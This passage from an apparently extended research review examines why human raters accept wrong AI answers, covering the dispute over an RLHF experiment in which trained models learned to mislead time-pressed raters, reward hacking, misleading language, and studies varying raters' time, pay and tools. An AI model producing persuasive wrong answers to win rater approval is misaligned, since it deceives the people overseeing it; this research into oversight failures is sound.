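In three minutes, a person reading about 240 words a minute can read about 720 words, or 19% of the average passage. Reading a 150-word argument first would take nearly 40 seconds and leave time for about 15% of the passage. The longest passage in the dataset, at 7,759 tokens, would take 24 minutes. Even a fast reader, at 400 words a minute, would need almost ten minutes for the average passage, and finishing it in three would require reading about 1,300 words a minute.

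Raters don't always need the whole passage. People who checked the dataset's questions without a time limit also recorded how much of the text each question required. They judged that at least a long paragraph or two was needed for 81.3% of the questions in the harder subset and 73.9% in the easier subset. A rater can read a paragraph or two in three minutes if they know where to look. The model's argument may direct them to a place in the text, but it will be the wrong place if the argument is misleading.

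Although these readers formally had access to the source, they were therefore closer to raters without it. If the models in the previous section are right, more time should have helped them considerably, but extra pay should have done little because they already used all the time they had. The shortage of time would also explain why their verdicts were only slightly better than guesses even before RLHF, although the people who set the gold labels agreed on answers.

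Wen and colleagues fixed the time limits at 3 to 10 minutes and never tested longer ones. They didn't vary expertise or access to tools either. Their list of limitations includes the fixed time limits and the lack of raters with differing abilities. Programmers accepted fewer wrong outputs than readers did, but comparing the two tasks can't show which difference was responsible, because the programmers also had more time, different skills, a way to run code, another pay scheme and another kind of problem.

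### A dispute about the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that faults in the training set-up may account for much of the effect. Their article appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They had planned to build on the experiment, and began by re-running its code for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

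They then noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. When they looked for a reason, they found that neither the language model nor the reward model had the information it needed.

The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the language model saw only the opening. Chandna and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as insufficient. These are rough estimates, since GPT-4o answered 5% to 8% of the questions wrongly even with the full text.

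The reward models received the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. In the terms of the previous section, the training used a rater who lacked the information, and judging more carefully wouldn't have helped. Even if the reward had favoured the right answer, the language model couldn't have worked it out on most questions.

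Chandna and colleagues then changed three things. They gave the full story to both models. They replaced Llama-2-7B, which can't take in enough text for that, with the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before answering rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. (An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%.)

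This large difference doesn't establish that the missing text was the only cause of the reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as a rising reward together with falling accuracy. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible, but when they kept the new model and instructions and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but something about the old model or instructions must have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

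Their definition is also too narrow for studying false acceptance. A model can get better at defending its wrong answers while its accuracy stays at 50%, which raises both approval and false acceptance. Chandna and colleagues had no human raters in the further run, so they could not show whether this happened. They also tested only one of the three training set-ups, citing a tight computing budget, with each run taking about three days on eight high-end processors.

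Chandna and colleagues found milder problems for programming. The code cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. They say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### The reply

The re-examination includes a response from Wen and colleagues, who say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design because the experiment was meant to simulate flawed supervision. They still consider it unintended that the language models misled human raters, because nothing in the training asked for or directly rewarded deceiving people, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

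They say leaving out the passage is realistic because people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. They defend shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts text this way. They add that the largest AI companies may be able to afford long inputs, but many others may not.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these features. They are right about the shortened stories. But the paper's appendix lists the inputs to the reward model trained on human verdicts, and the passage isn't among them. The paper doesn't point out or explain this omission.

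The reading-time estimate gives the reply some support. If raters can read less than a fifth of the passage in three minutes, a reward model without the passage resembles a hurried rater, though it exaggerates how little such a rater reads. But this doesn't justify shortening the stories, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold text from the answering model. A model that has read the whole story can learn to give right answers if they are easier to defend, and in the corrected set-up RLHF did teach the model to give more right answers.

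### Which findings the faults affect

The faults are in the training, which took place before the timed raters did their work. The raters had the full passage or could run the code, and the answers they judged were actually right or wrong. The measured false acceptance rates are therefore still valid, whatever made the answers persuasive. Screened, paid readers who used all their time accepted 65% to 70% of a set of wrong answers, and experienced programmers accepted 48%.

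The reading results may come from unusual models. If the original trained models had the same habit as the re-run ones, they argued for the same answer letter almost every time and had usually not seen the relevant part of the story. It is not reassuring that they still misled readers so often, but we can infer little from this about how often an AI that knows the text and is usually right would mislead them.

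The re-examination casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such answers, and on how large the effect would be. The doubt is serious for the reading task, where the training gave the model almost no way to improve except by sounding more convincing. It is milder for the programming task, because the two easy tests rewarded some correctness and most prompts were complete. Despite its small number of raters, the programming experiment is therefore better evidence that training against an easy check produces errors the check misses.

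A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports part of their explanation. They trained models directly on the gold labels and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the stand-ins. This indicates that the flawed reward, and not just further training, contributed a lot to making wrong answers more convincing. But the control can't show whether real raters' verdicts are flawed enough to have the same effect.

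*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another training experiment, which supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. RLHF raised the share of replies that received a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. On a set of political questions, these increases were modest, at about 4% to 10%. Because these figures describe the replies, they don't show how many wrong answers a rater would accept.

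Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a language model for misleading people. They think this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions, which they distinguish from systems trained on paid raters' verdicts.

The most informative experiment would give the language model the whole passage and train the reward model on the judgments of people who had only three minutes to read it. Wen and colleagues withheld most of the text from the language model and all of it from the reward model, while Chandna and colleagues gave both models all of it. Neither team tested a language model that can find the right answer but learns from raters who don't have time to check it.

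## Experiments that vary time

Wen and colleagues gave every rater on a task the same time limit, but other researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without one. Most of these experiments studied people who answer a question themselves and may copy an AI's answer, rather than raters who mark an answer right or wrong. Copying a wrong answer is a form of false acceptance, but someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer can still give a different wrong one.

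### An assistant with hidden errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. A chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions, randomised for each puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

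Their first study had no time limit and shows what the chatbot did to unhurried people. Of 359 participants in a university laboratory, 121 worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 had the chatbot. They got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which is 25 points above and 14 points below the people working alone. (The paper's abstract rounds the fall to 15.)

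Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of that influence. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who opened it.

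### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In the second study, 228 people had a 30-second countdown on each puzzle and 257 had no limit. Everyone had the chatbot, except on one randomly placed puzzle that they did alone. Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if the time ran out.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, working alone | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct, chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
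| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a right answer, once the chat was open | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer, once the chat was open | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The limit clearly made people worse at the puzzles, but they followed wrong answers about as often as they did without it. How often they followed right answers fell more. On the measures defined earlier, discrimination ($d'$) fell from about 0.2 to −0.1 and acceptance bias ($c$) rose from −0.76 to −0.52, so people became slightly more inclined to reject whatever the chatbot offered. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how selectively people followed advice (p = 0.10), and both values of $d'$ are close to zero.

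Another result in the same paper seems to show the opposite. Shaw and Nave pooled all their studies, including a third one on pay and feedback, and reported that time pressure increased "cognitive surrender", their name for uncritically adopting an AI's answer, with an odds ratio of 3.19.

Most of the conflict comes from what the odds ratio compares. It covers only puzzles where someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer, and it compares people who followed that answer with people who rejected it *and* solved the puzzle. Time pressure mostly turned successful corrections into failed ones. The share who rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. The share who followed the wrong answer rose only from about 76% to 80%. The odds of following the answer rather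 than correcting it therefore rose roughly threefold, from about 76:18 to 80:6.

The two analyses still differ slightly: the rate of following wrong answers under the limit is 72% in the first and 80% in the second. Timeouts may explain the gap. If one in ten of these puzzles timed out and the first analysis counted them as not followed, the rate among completed answers would be 80%. Someone who runs out of time hasn't accepted anything, so neither way of counting is obviously right, but the choice could hide a small rise in false acceptance.

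Shaw and Nave assigned the time limit at random, but participants chose whether to open the chat, and a countdown may change who opens it. That alone could make the rates of following advice differ between the two groups. The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

### A timer that nobody enforced

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer increase in false acceptance. Participants played doctors who used a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an effective but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a reason, which participants could check against the rules. Swaroop and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a participant chose the medicine the AI recommended and it wasn't the best one.

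In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without on-screen timers. One timer allowed 60 seconds per patient. When it reached zero, the digits turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. Among people who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, over-reliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them (p = 0.008). Among those who had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, it was 36% without timers and 44% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

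Under time pressure, the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 when the recommendation was shown at the start, compared with a fall from 0.66 to 0.51 for people with no AI. Over-reliance rose by 18 points, but this had little effect on the average score because only 40% of the recommendations were faulty and half of those still earned half marks. On average, the AI protected people from time pressure because they copied it more, which accuracy scores alone would not show.

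Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often participants followed the best recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether the timers made participants worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones or more willing to accept any recommendation, though both seem plausible.

In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. When the recommendation came at the start, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.13). But people who had been through a timed shift kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. Because the timers also affected the untimed shifts, experiments that switch the same people between conditions may underestimate the effect of time pressure.

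### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the same people with and without time pressure, because experts are hard to recruit. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all qualified pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real cell detector that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

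The main measure was how far people moved towards the AI. If $I$ is the estimate a person made alone, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the person's estimate with the AI's help, the weight given to the advice is

$$w = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}.$$

A pathologist who estimated 20% alone, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and then answered 30% would score 0.5, having moved halfway toward the AI's estimate. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

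This measure of reliance counts a move towards good advice the same as a move towards bad advice. It is also sensitive to noise. If the same pathologist ignored the AI completely but happened to say 25% the second time, the formula would still give 0.25. If hurried estimates vary more between occasions, some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 might not be reliance. In a separate regression analysis, however, the AI's estimate also carried more weight with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41).

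Relying more on the AI when rushed may have been sensible, because the pathologists' own estimates were worse under time pressure and so deserved less weight. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted some accepted errors. They used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which matters for whether a sample is suitable for DNA sequencing, and counted cases in which a person was on the correct side of it alone but ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. There were 19 such cases in each condition, with and without the countdown, out of 280 judgements per condition. This 7% is not a false acceptance rate, because the 280 judgements include those where the AI was right. It also leaves out mistakes that the person and the AI shared from the start. Among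 the 19 cases in each condition, the final answers were further from the truth with the countdown (28 points off, compared with 19 without it), but 19 cases per condition is very little evidence.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The weight they gave its advice fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under five years to over 15, or by 0.18 from bottom to top. Only two participants had under five years' experience, while 15 had over 15 years, so the bottom of the scale is poorly measured. The lower weight also doesn't show that experienced pathologists were better at spotting bad advice, since they may have moved less towards all advice, good or bad.

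### Discrimination or acceptance bias

Two experiments on news give better evidence of what time pressure changes. People in both judged whether a given statement was true, which is closer to a rater's job than solving a puzzle with help.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed 760 Americans 16 true and 16 false headlines. The study did not involve AI. Half of the participants had to answer within six seconds or lose their bonus for that headline, and the others could take as long as they liked. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. Discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17, a difference well outside the margin of error. The tendency to answer "false" stayed about the same.

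These estimates are for headlines that participants hadn't seen before. Converted to acceptance rates for a typical person and headline, they imply that acceptance of false headlines rose from about 13% to 18% and acceptance of true headlines fell from about 63% to 60%. Hurrying made people less accurate on both kinds of headline, rather than more likely to accept headlines in general.

In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026), a server collected news as it was published and had GPT-4 rewrite some items to include false information. For two weeks, 110 people received three items a day on their phones and rated how likely each was to be accurate, from 1 to 5. They had only seven seconds to read a random selection of the items, but could take as long as they liked to rate them.

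Without the seven-second limit, false items scored about 1.1 points lower than true ones. The limit shrank that gap by a quarter, so discrimination fell here as well. Nearly all of the change came from false items, whose ratings rose by 0.22, while ratings of true items didn't change significantly. The most likely reason is that the limit applied to reading. GPT-4 had planted an error in each false item, which was otherwise ordinary news, so a person who read too fast to notice the error would see nothing wrong. True items had no such error to miss. If this explanation is right, time limits should affect ratings of long AI outputs with buried errors more as they did here than as they did with Sultan and colleagues' headlines.

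Shevchenko and colleagues used a rating scale, so their result doesn't give a false acceptance rate. But both experiments suggest that a shortage of time mainly weakens people's ability to tell true from false. This is worse for developers than a greater tendency to accept answers, which they can sometimes offset by asking raters to be stricter.

### Limits that bind

A time limit longer than a rater would take anyway should have little effect, except perhaps by making the rater nervous. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* reports an experiment in which 20 people were less accurate with a one-second limit than with limits of two or four seconds. They seldom needed more than two seconds. With the one-second limit, they overran on a quarter of the trials, and six of the 20 failed to keep to the limit over the whole experiment.

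The tightness of the time limits helps explain why the effects above differ in size. Sultan and colleagues chose six seconds because people in a pilot study took a median of 6.9 seconds with no limit. Their limit therefore cut short a little over half of the judgements, often by only a second or two, so the three-point loss of accuracy probably underestimates the effect of severe time pressure.

The alien experiment shows that people can also treat a time limit as a signal to hurry. Participants who saw the recommendation at the start averaged 76 seconds per patient without timers, but only 41 seconds when the suggested limit was 60. A developer who displays a target time may get much faster work than the target requires, and more false acceptances.

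The effect of a time limit also depends on which step it applies to. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Giving people less time before the initial answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to revise usually reduced it, presumably because changing an answer also takes time. A rater who begins with no answer and has to approve or reject what is on the screen lacks that protection.

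None of these limits was longer than a minute, and most of the tasks could be done in seconds. None of these experiments varied how long people had to read a long document, so the results can't show how much raters like Wen and colleagues' readers would benefit from more time. Those readers' three-minute limit constrained them far more than the six-second limit constrained Sultan and colleagues' participants.

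### Why time spent is poor evidence

Records of how long raters took can't replace these experiments, and they can mislead in either direction.

Hard items take longer, so longer judgements can go with more false acceptances even when extra time helps. A rater with no time limit might spend 20 seconds on easy answers and accept 10% of the wrong ones, but spend 60 seconds on hard answers and accept 40%. Cutting the time for hard answers to 30 seconds might raise that 40% to 60%. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of medical annotation in which people spent extra time on cases where the AI was wrong and were still less accurate on them.

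Differences between people have the opposite effect. Careful raters take longer and make fewer mistakes, so slow raters would look better than fast ones even if forcing the fast ones to wait changed nothing. In the alien experiment, people who over-relied more also answered faster, both with and without timers. (The correlations in the paper, −0.04 and −0.02, are too small to be significant with so few people, so they are probably regression slopes.) Over-reliance was also fairly stable from the first half of the session to the second, which suggests that much of the link between speed and over-reliance reflects lasting differences between participants.

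Comparing the time limits in the face-matching experiment shows that people were less accurate when they had only a second. The response times under that limit could, on their own, suggest that speed made no difference, because people were no less accurate on the trials where they overran than on the others. But they probably overran on the pairs that needed a longer look.

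## Experiments that vary pay and penalties

The checking formula predicts that higher pay helps raters who are able to check, and the effect of the 50-cent bonus in the maze experiment fitted that prediction. Later experiments on other tasks had mixed results. In two of them, people paid for accuracy copied fewer wrong AI answers. In a third, a bonus equal to an hour's pay did not help raters who saw an AI's verdict and reasoning.

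### Ten cents gained or lost

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that language models tend to invent, so the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

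Three of the experiments, with 2,508 people, randomly varied both the AI and the financial stakes. With stakes, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Without stakes, their answers didn't affect their pay. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Without stakes → with stakes | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
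|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request (Study 2) | 10.0% → 17.3% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 88.6% → 80.9% |
| AI on request, reminder of stakes at each question (Study 3) | 10.5% → 16.0% | 1.7% → 7.8% | 87.8% → 76.2% |
| AI shown automatically, same reminder (Study 4) | 7.2% → 14.3% | 1.2% → 7.1% | 91.6% → 78.6% |
| No AI (Study 2) | 27.6% → 33.4% | 17.3% → 21.1% | 55.1% → 45.5% |
| No AI (Study 3) | 27.8% → 26.9% | 31.7% → 40.7% | 40.5% → 32.4% |
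| No AI (Study 4) | 27.1% → 27.1% | 34.5% → 39.3% | 38.4% → 33.6% |

Stakes raised correctness by about five to seven points among people with AI advice. (The paper's tables show this, although one of its summary sentences wrongly places the gain among people without AI.) In Studies 3 and 4, stakes made no difference to correctness among people without AI, so the money seems to have made people with AI more willing to use what they already knew, and probably didn't lead people to remember more. Even with stakes, people with AI did much worse than people without it.

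Part of the gain in correctness came from participants asking the AI less often. In Study 2, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions with stakes and 5.4 without. In Study 3, they asked on 4.5 with stakes and 5.3 without. But correctness rose just as much in Study 4, where the advice appeared whether or not participants wanted it, so some of them must have rejected advice shown on the screen.

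Even with a penalty for wrong answers, participants rarely answered "I don't know". Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI advice and stakes were right 14% to 17% of the time, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, when declining would have cost them nothing. But in Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, theirs averaged 73.5 out of 100. Someone who is 73.5% sure should answer, so the penalty gave them no reason to decline. In the checking formula, the money changed the stakes but not participants' mistaken estimate of $a$, the chance that the AI was right.

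Marcoccia and colleagues don't report how often people copied the AI, so some of the wrong answers may have been participants' own guesses. Copying could also earn credit, because the answer key accepts "green" for the colour of a turtle and one of the 18 recorded suggestions was the same answer. A participant who copied every suggestion would therefore score about 6%, not far below what people with AI scored when nothing was at stake.

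A bigger limitation is that almost none of the advice was good. A participant who became suspicious of all advice would look just like one who had learned to spot errors, so the experiments can't separate discrimination from acceptance bias. The researchers also didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere.

### A bonus combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave's third study can separate discrimination from acceptance bias, because the chatbot was again right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They recruited 450 people online. People in one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The control group got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

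| | Control | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer, once the chat was open | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed a wrong answer, once the chat was open | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct, working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows give a $d'$ of about 0.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the other group, with a $c$ of −1.0 and −0.8 respectively. So the second group was much better at telling right advice from wrong and only slightly warier in general. This is the largest improvement in any of the pay experiments.

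We cannot tell how much of this effect the money caused, because feedback alone could have produced it in at least two ways. After a few puzzles, participants could work out that the chatbot was often wrong, which would lower their estimate of $a$ and give them a reason to check even without a bonus. They would also learn that the obvious answer to these puzzles tends to be a trap, which helps with the remaining puzzles whether or not the chatbot is involved. The bonus may have made people try harder, or it may have mattered only because feedback showed them that they were losing money. Separating these explanations would take two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only the feedback.

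The bottom row suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with the AI. People in the bonus group got 22 points better at the puzzle they did alone. They were still 19 points less accurate when the chatbot was set to be wrong than when they worked alone, compared with 12 points in the control group. Each person did only one puzzle alone, so this difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less damage in the bonus group.

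### A bonus that made no difference

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus on work much closer to a rater's real job. (They are a different team from the Jain and colleagues who tested AI judges on student feedback.) Their raters, also recruited online, decided whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. All of them could search the web, and some also had help from an AI fact-checker. One version of the fact-checker showed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, while another showed only search results and quotations.

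Raters in the bonus groups received an extra payment equal to their hourly rate if they made at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time.

The bonus didn't improve overall accuracy. Without AI help, raters were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With search results and quotations, the figures were 73.3% and 72.4%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 69.8% of the time without the bonus and slightly less often with it.

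On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus did seem to help raters who had no AI. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did far worse on these sentences, and the paper's regression estimates imply that they got only about four in ten right, with or without the bonus. (Being misled here means agreeing with a wrong verdict from the AI, which could be the rejection of a true sentence as well as the acceptance of a false one.)

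The bonus slowed raters by about the same amount in each group, so it seems to have increased their effort. But the extra effort didn't protect raters who saw the AI's argument from accepting wrong answers. They may have spent the extra time reading the argument rather than testing it, although the experiment didn't record this.

### Paying people to answer for themselves

All three of these payment rules reward the right final answer, however the person reached it. To offset the effort of working alone, Holstein and colleagues propose an extra bonus, $\theta$, for people who choose to solve the problem themselves and get it right. In the notation of the checking formula, with $q$ now the chance of being right when solving alone, a person should solve it when

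$$(q - a)\,S + q\,\theta > \lambda.$$

If $\theta = \lambda/q$, the bonus repays the effort on average, and the person should solve the problem exactly when they are more likely to be right than the AI. For example, if solving takes effort worth 2 pence and succeeds 80% of the time, the bonus should be 2.5 pence. Setting this bonus is difficult because effort and ability vary between people and items, and an employer can't observe either directly.

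One experiment gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the item themselves. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct classification. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct classification, plus another 3 pence if they had solved the item themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the item themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payout was £1.80 in all three groups.

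| | Baseline | Bonus on every item | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Rate of choosing "solve", then giving the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonuses changed which button people pressed far more than they changed people's answers. Many participants chose to solve the item themselves but then entered the AI's answer, and some wrote afterwards that they did this for the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. Measuring over-reliance by button presses alone would therefore have made the bonuses look much more effective than they were.

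The targeted bonus looks better, with accuracy gains of one point overall and 7 points on the photographs where people usually beat the AI, but neither gain would be significant on an ordinary test. The paper reports both as highly significant. With 60 people per group, the overall gain (0.09 standard deviations) would normally give a $t$ statistic of about 0.5, but the paper reports 5.04. Its method gives more weight to people whose averages are more precise, and the test seems to have treated those weights as extra participants. The changes in button-pressing are large enough that they would still be significant on an ordinary test.

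### Which differences could explain the conflict

| | Reward | Penalty for an error | Feedback | Ways to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents per right answer | 10 cents | None reported | Memory; other sources not recorded |
| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer | None | After every puzzle | Solving the puzzle |
| Jain and colleagues | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | None, apart from missing the bonus | None reported during the task | Web search, and quotations in the assisted groups |
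| Holstein and colleagues | 3 to 9 pence per right answer | None | None reported | Looking at the photograph |

The size of the stake probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since the bonus that failed was generous. The penalty doesn't explain it either, because Shaw and Nave found the largest effect without one, and Marcoccia and colleagues never tested a penalty separately from a reward.

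The form of the bonus may have mattered, because a bonus for reaching 80% accuracy gives a rater little reason to care about any single verdict. A rater who makes 36 ratings, about the average in these groups, and is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance of reaching the threshold. Improving to 75% would raise that chance to only 29%. Raters who doubted that they could reach 80% might reasonably have ignored the bonus, but the raters slowed down, which suggests that many didn't ignore it.

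Feedback is a more likely explanation, since it was present only where the effect was largest. Stakes can't influence people who are confidently wrong until they find out they are wrong, and they don't learn that from a bonus paid at the end.

The starting level of care also differed. In the film and puzzle experiments, people without the incentive earned nothing extra for a correct answer. Jain and colleagues paid raters by the hour, explained why the work was important, asked for quality over quantity and warned that the AI could mislead. Their raters spent about four minutes on each sentence even without a bonus, so they may already have been too careful for a bonus to make much difference. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research by Ho and colleagues on online piecework, which found that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where extra effort leads to better work.

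Whether raters can check answers at all explains less of their response to money than the theory suggests. The raters who responded least had web search and plenty of time, while people answering from memory did respond. However, a web search may not settle a disputed fact, whereas a puzzle has a definite solution that a person can work out and recognise.

Finally, imprecision explains part of the conflict. Jain and colleagues had roughly 70 raters per group, and their estimate for assisted raters on the AI's errors has a margin of about eight points either way, based on the standard error of the same comparison among unassisted raters. They could have missed an improvement of 7 points, like those in the film experiments, but probably not one of 22 points. The results are therefore compatible with money having a small effect on its own and a large one only when it comes with feedback.

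### Paying for honest confidence

Developers may want to know how sure a rater is so they can send doubtful items to someone else. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a payment. It is *proper* if raters earn the most, on average, by stating the probability they really believe. Wen and colleagues did not use a proper rule for programmers' confidence payments.

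A simple proper rule pays $1 - (o - r)^2$ dollars, where $r$ is the stated probability that the answer is correct and $o$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a rater believes an answer has a 70% chance of being correct.

| Stated probability | Payment if correct | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
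| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Some payment rules give raters the highest expected pay for reporting their confidence honestly, but others that look just as reasonable reward overstating it. Suppose a rule pays $r$ dollars if the answer is correct and $1-r$ if it is wrong, where $r$ is the rater's reported probability that the answer is correct. A rater who is 70% sure would expect 58 cents for reporting that honestly and 70 cents for claiming certainty.

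A proper rule rewards people for reporting their beliefs, which may still be mistaken. It can also give them less reason to check than a flat payment does. If the rater in this example could settle the question by checking, checking would raise the expected payment by 21 cents under the proper rule, from 79 cents to a dollar, and by 30 cents under a flat payment of $1 for a correct yes-or-no verdict.

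Penalties have a similar limit. If a false acceptance costs a rater 30 cents and a false rejection costs 10, the rater should accept only answers that seem at least 75% likely to be correct. This unequal penalty makes the rater stricter, which shifts $c$, but it improves $d'$ only if it also leads the rater to check the answers.

### Pay per item and pay for agreement

When raters are paid per item and can always take another one, checking an answer means giving up pay from other items they could have judged in that time. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and each correct verdict pays 10 cents. A rater who accepts every answer takes 30 seconds per item, is right 80% of the time and earns $9.60 an hour. A rater who checks every answer takes two minutes per item, is right 95% of the time and earns $2.85 an hour.

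Raising the payment to $1 would multiply both figures by ten, so the careless rater would still earn more by the same ratio. A fine works better here. If each wrong verdict costs 40 cents, accepting everything earns nothing, while checking earns $2.25 an hour. Checking pays better than accepting everything only if the fine is more than 30 cents, three times the reward. Paying by the hour also removes the advantage of speed, but it doesn't reward accuracy.

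All of these schemes need a gold label for at least some items. Without any gold labels, a developer might pay raters for agreeing with each other. This works tolerably well if raters are usually right and make unrelated mistakes. In the fact-checking experiments, the majority verdict on a sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other works badly on answers that mislead most people in the same way. The readers hired by Wen and colleagues accepted 65% to 70% of a set of wrong answers from a model trained with RLHF. If a developer had paid each reader for matching another reader chosen at random, someone who found the error and rejected the answer would have been paid about a third of the time, and someone who accepted it about two thirds. Raters who expect this have a reason to report what they think others will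 say. A developer can avoid the problem by mixing in items with known answers and paying only for correct judgments on those, provided that raters can't recognise these items and the errors in them are as hard to catch as the errors in the rest.

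## Experiments that vary access to sources and tools

Extra time and pay help raters only if they have something to check an answer against, such as the original source, a search engine, or a second AI's opinion. In experiments that vary what raters get, a short extract from the source can work about as well as the whole source, while raters who get an AI's explanation work faster but miss many more errors.

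### Article, passages or explanation

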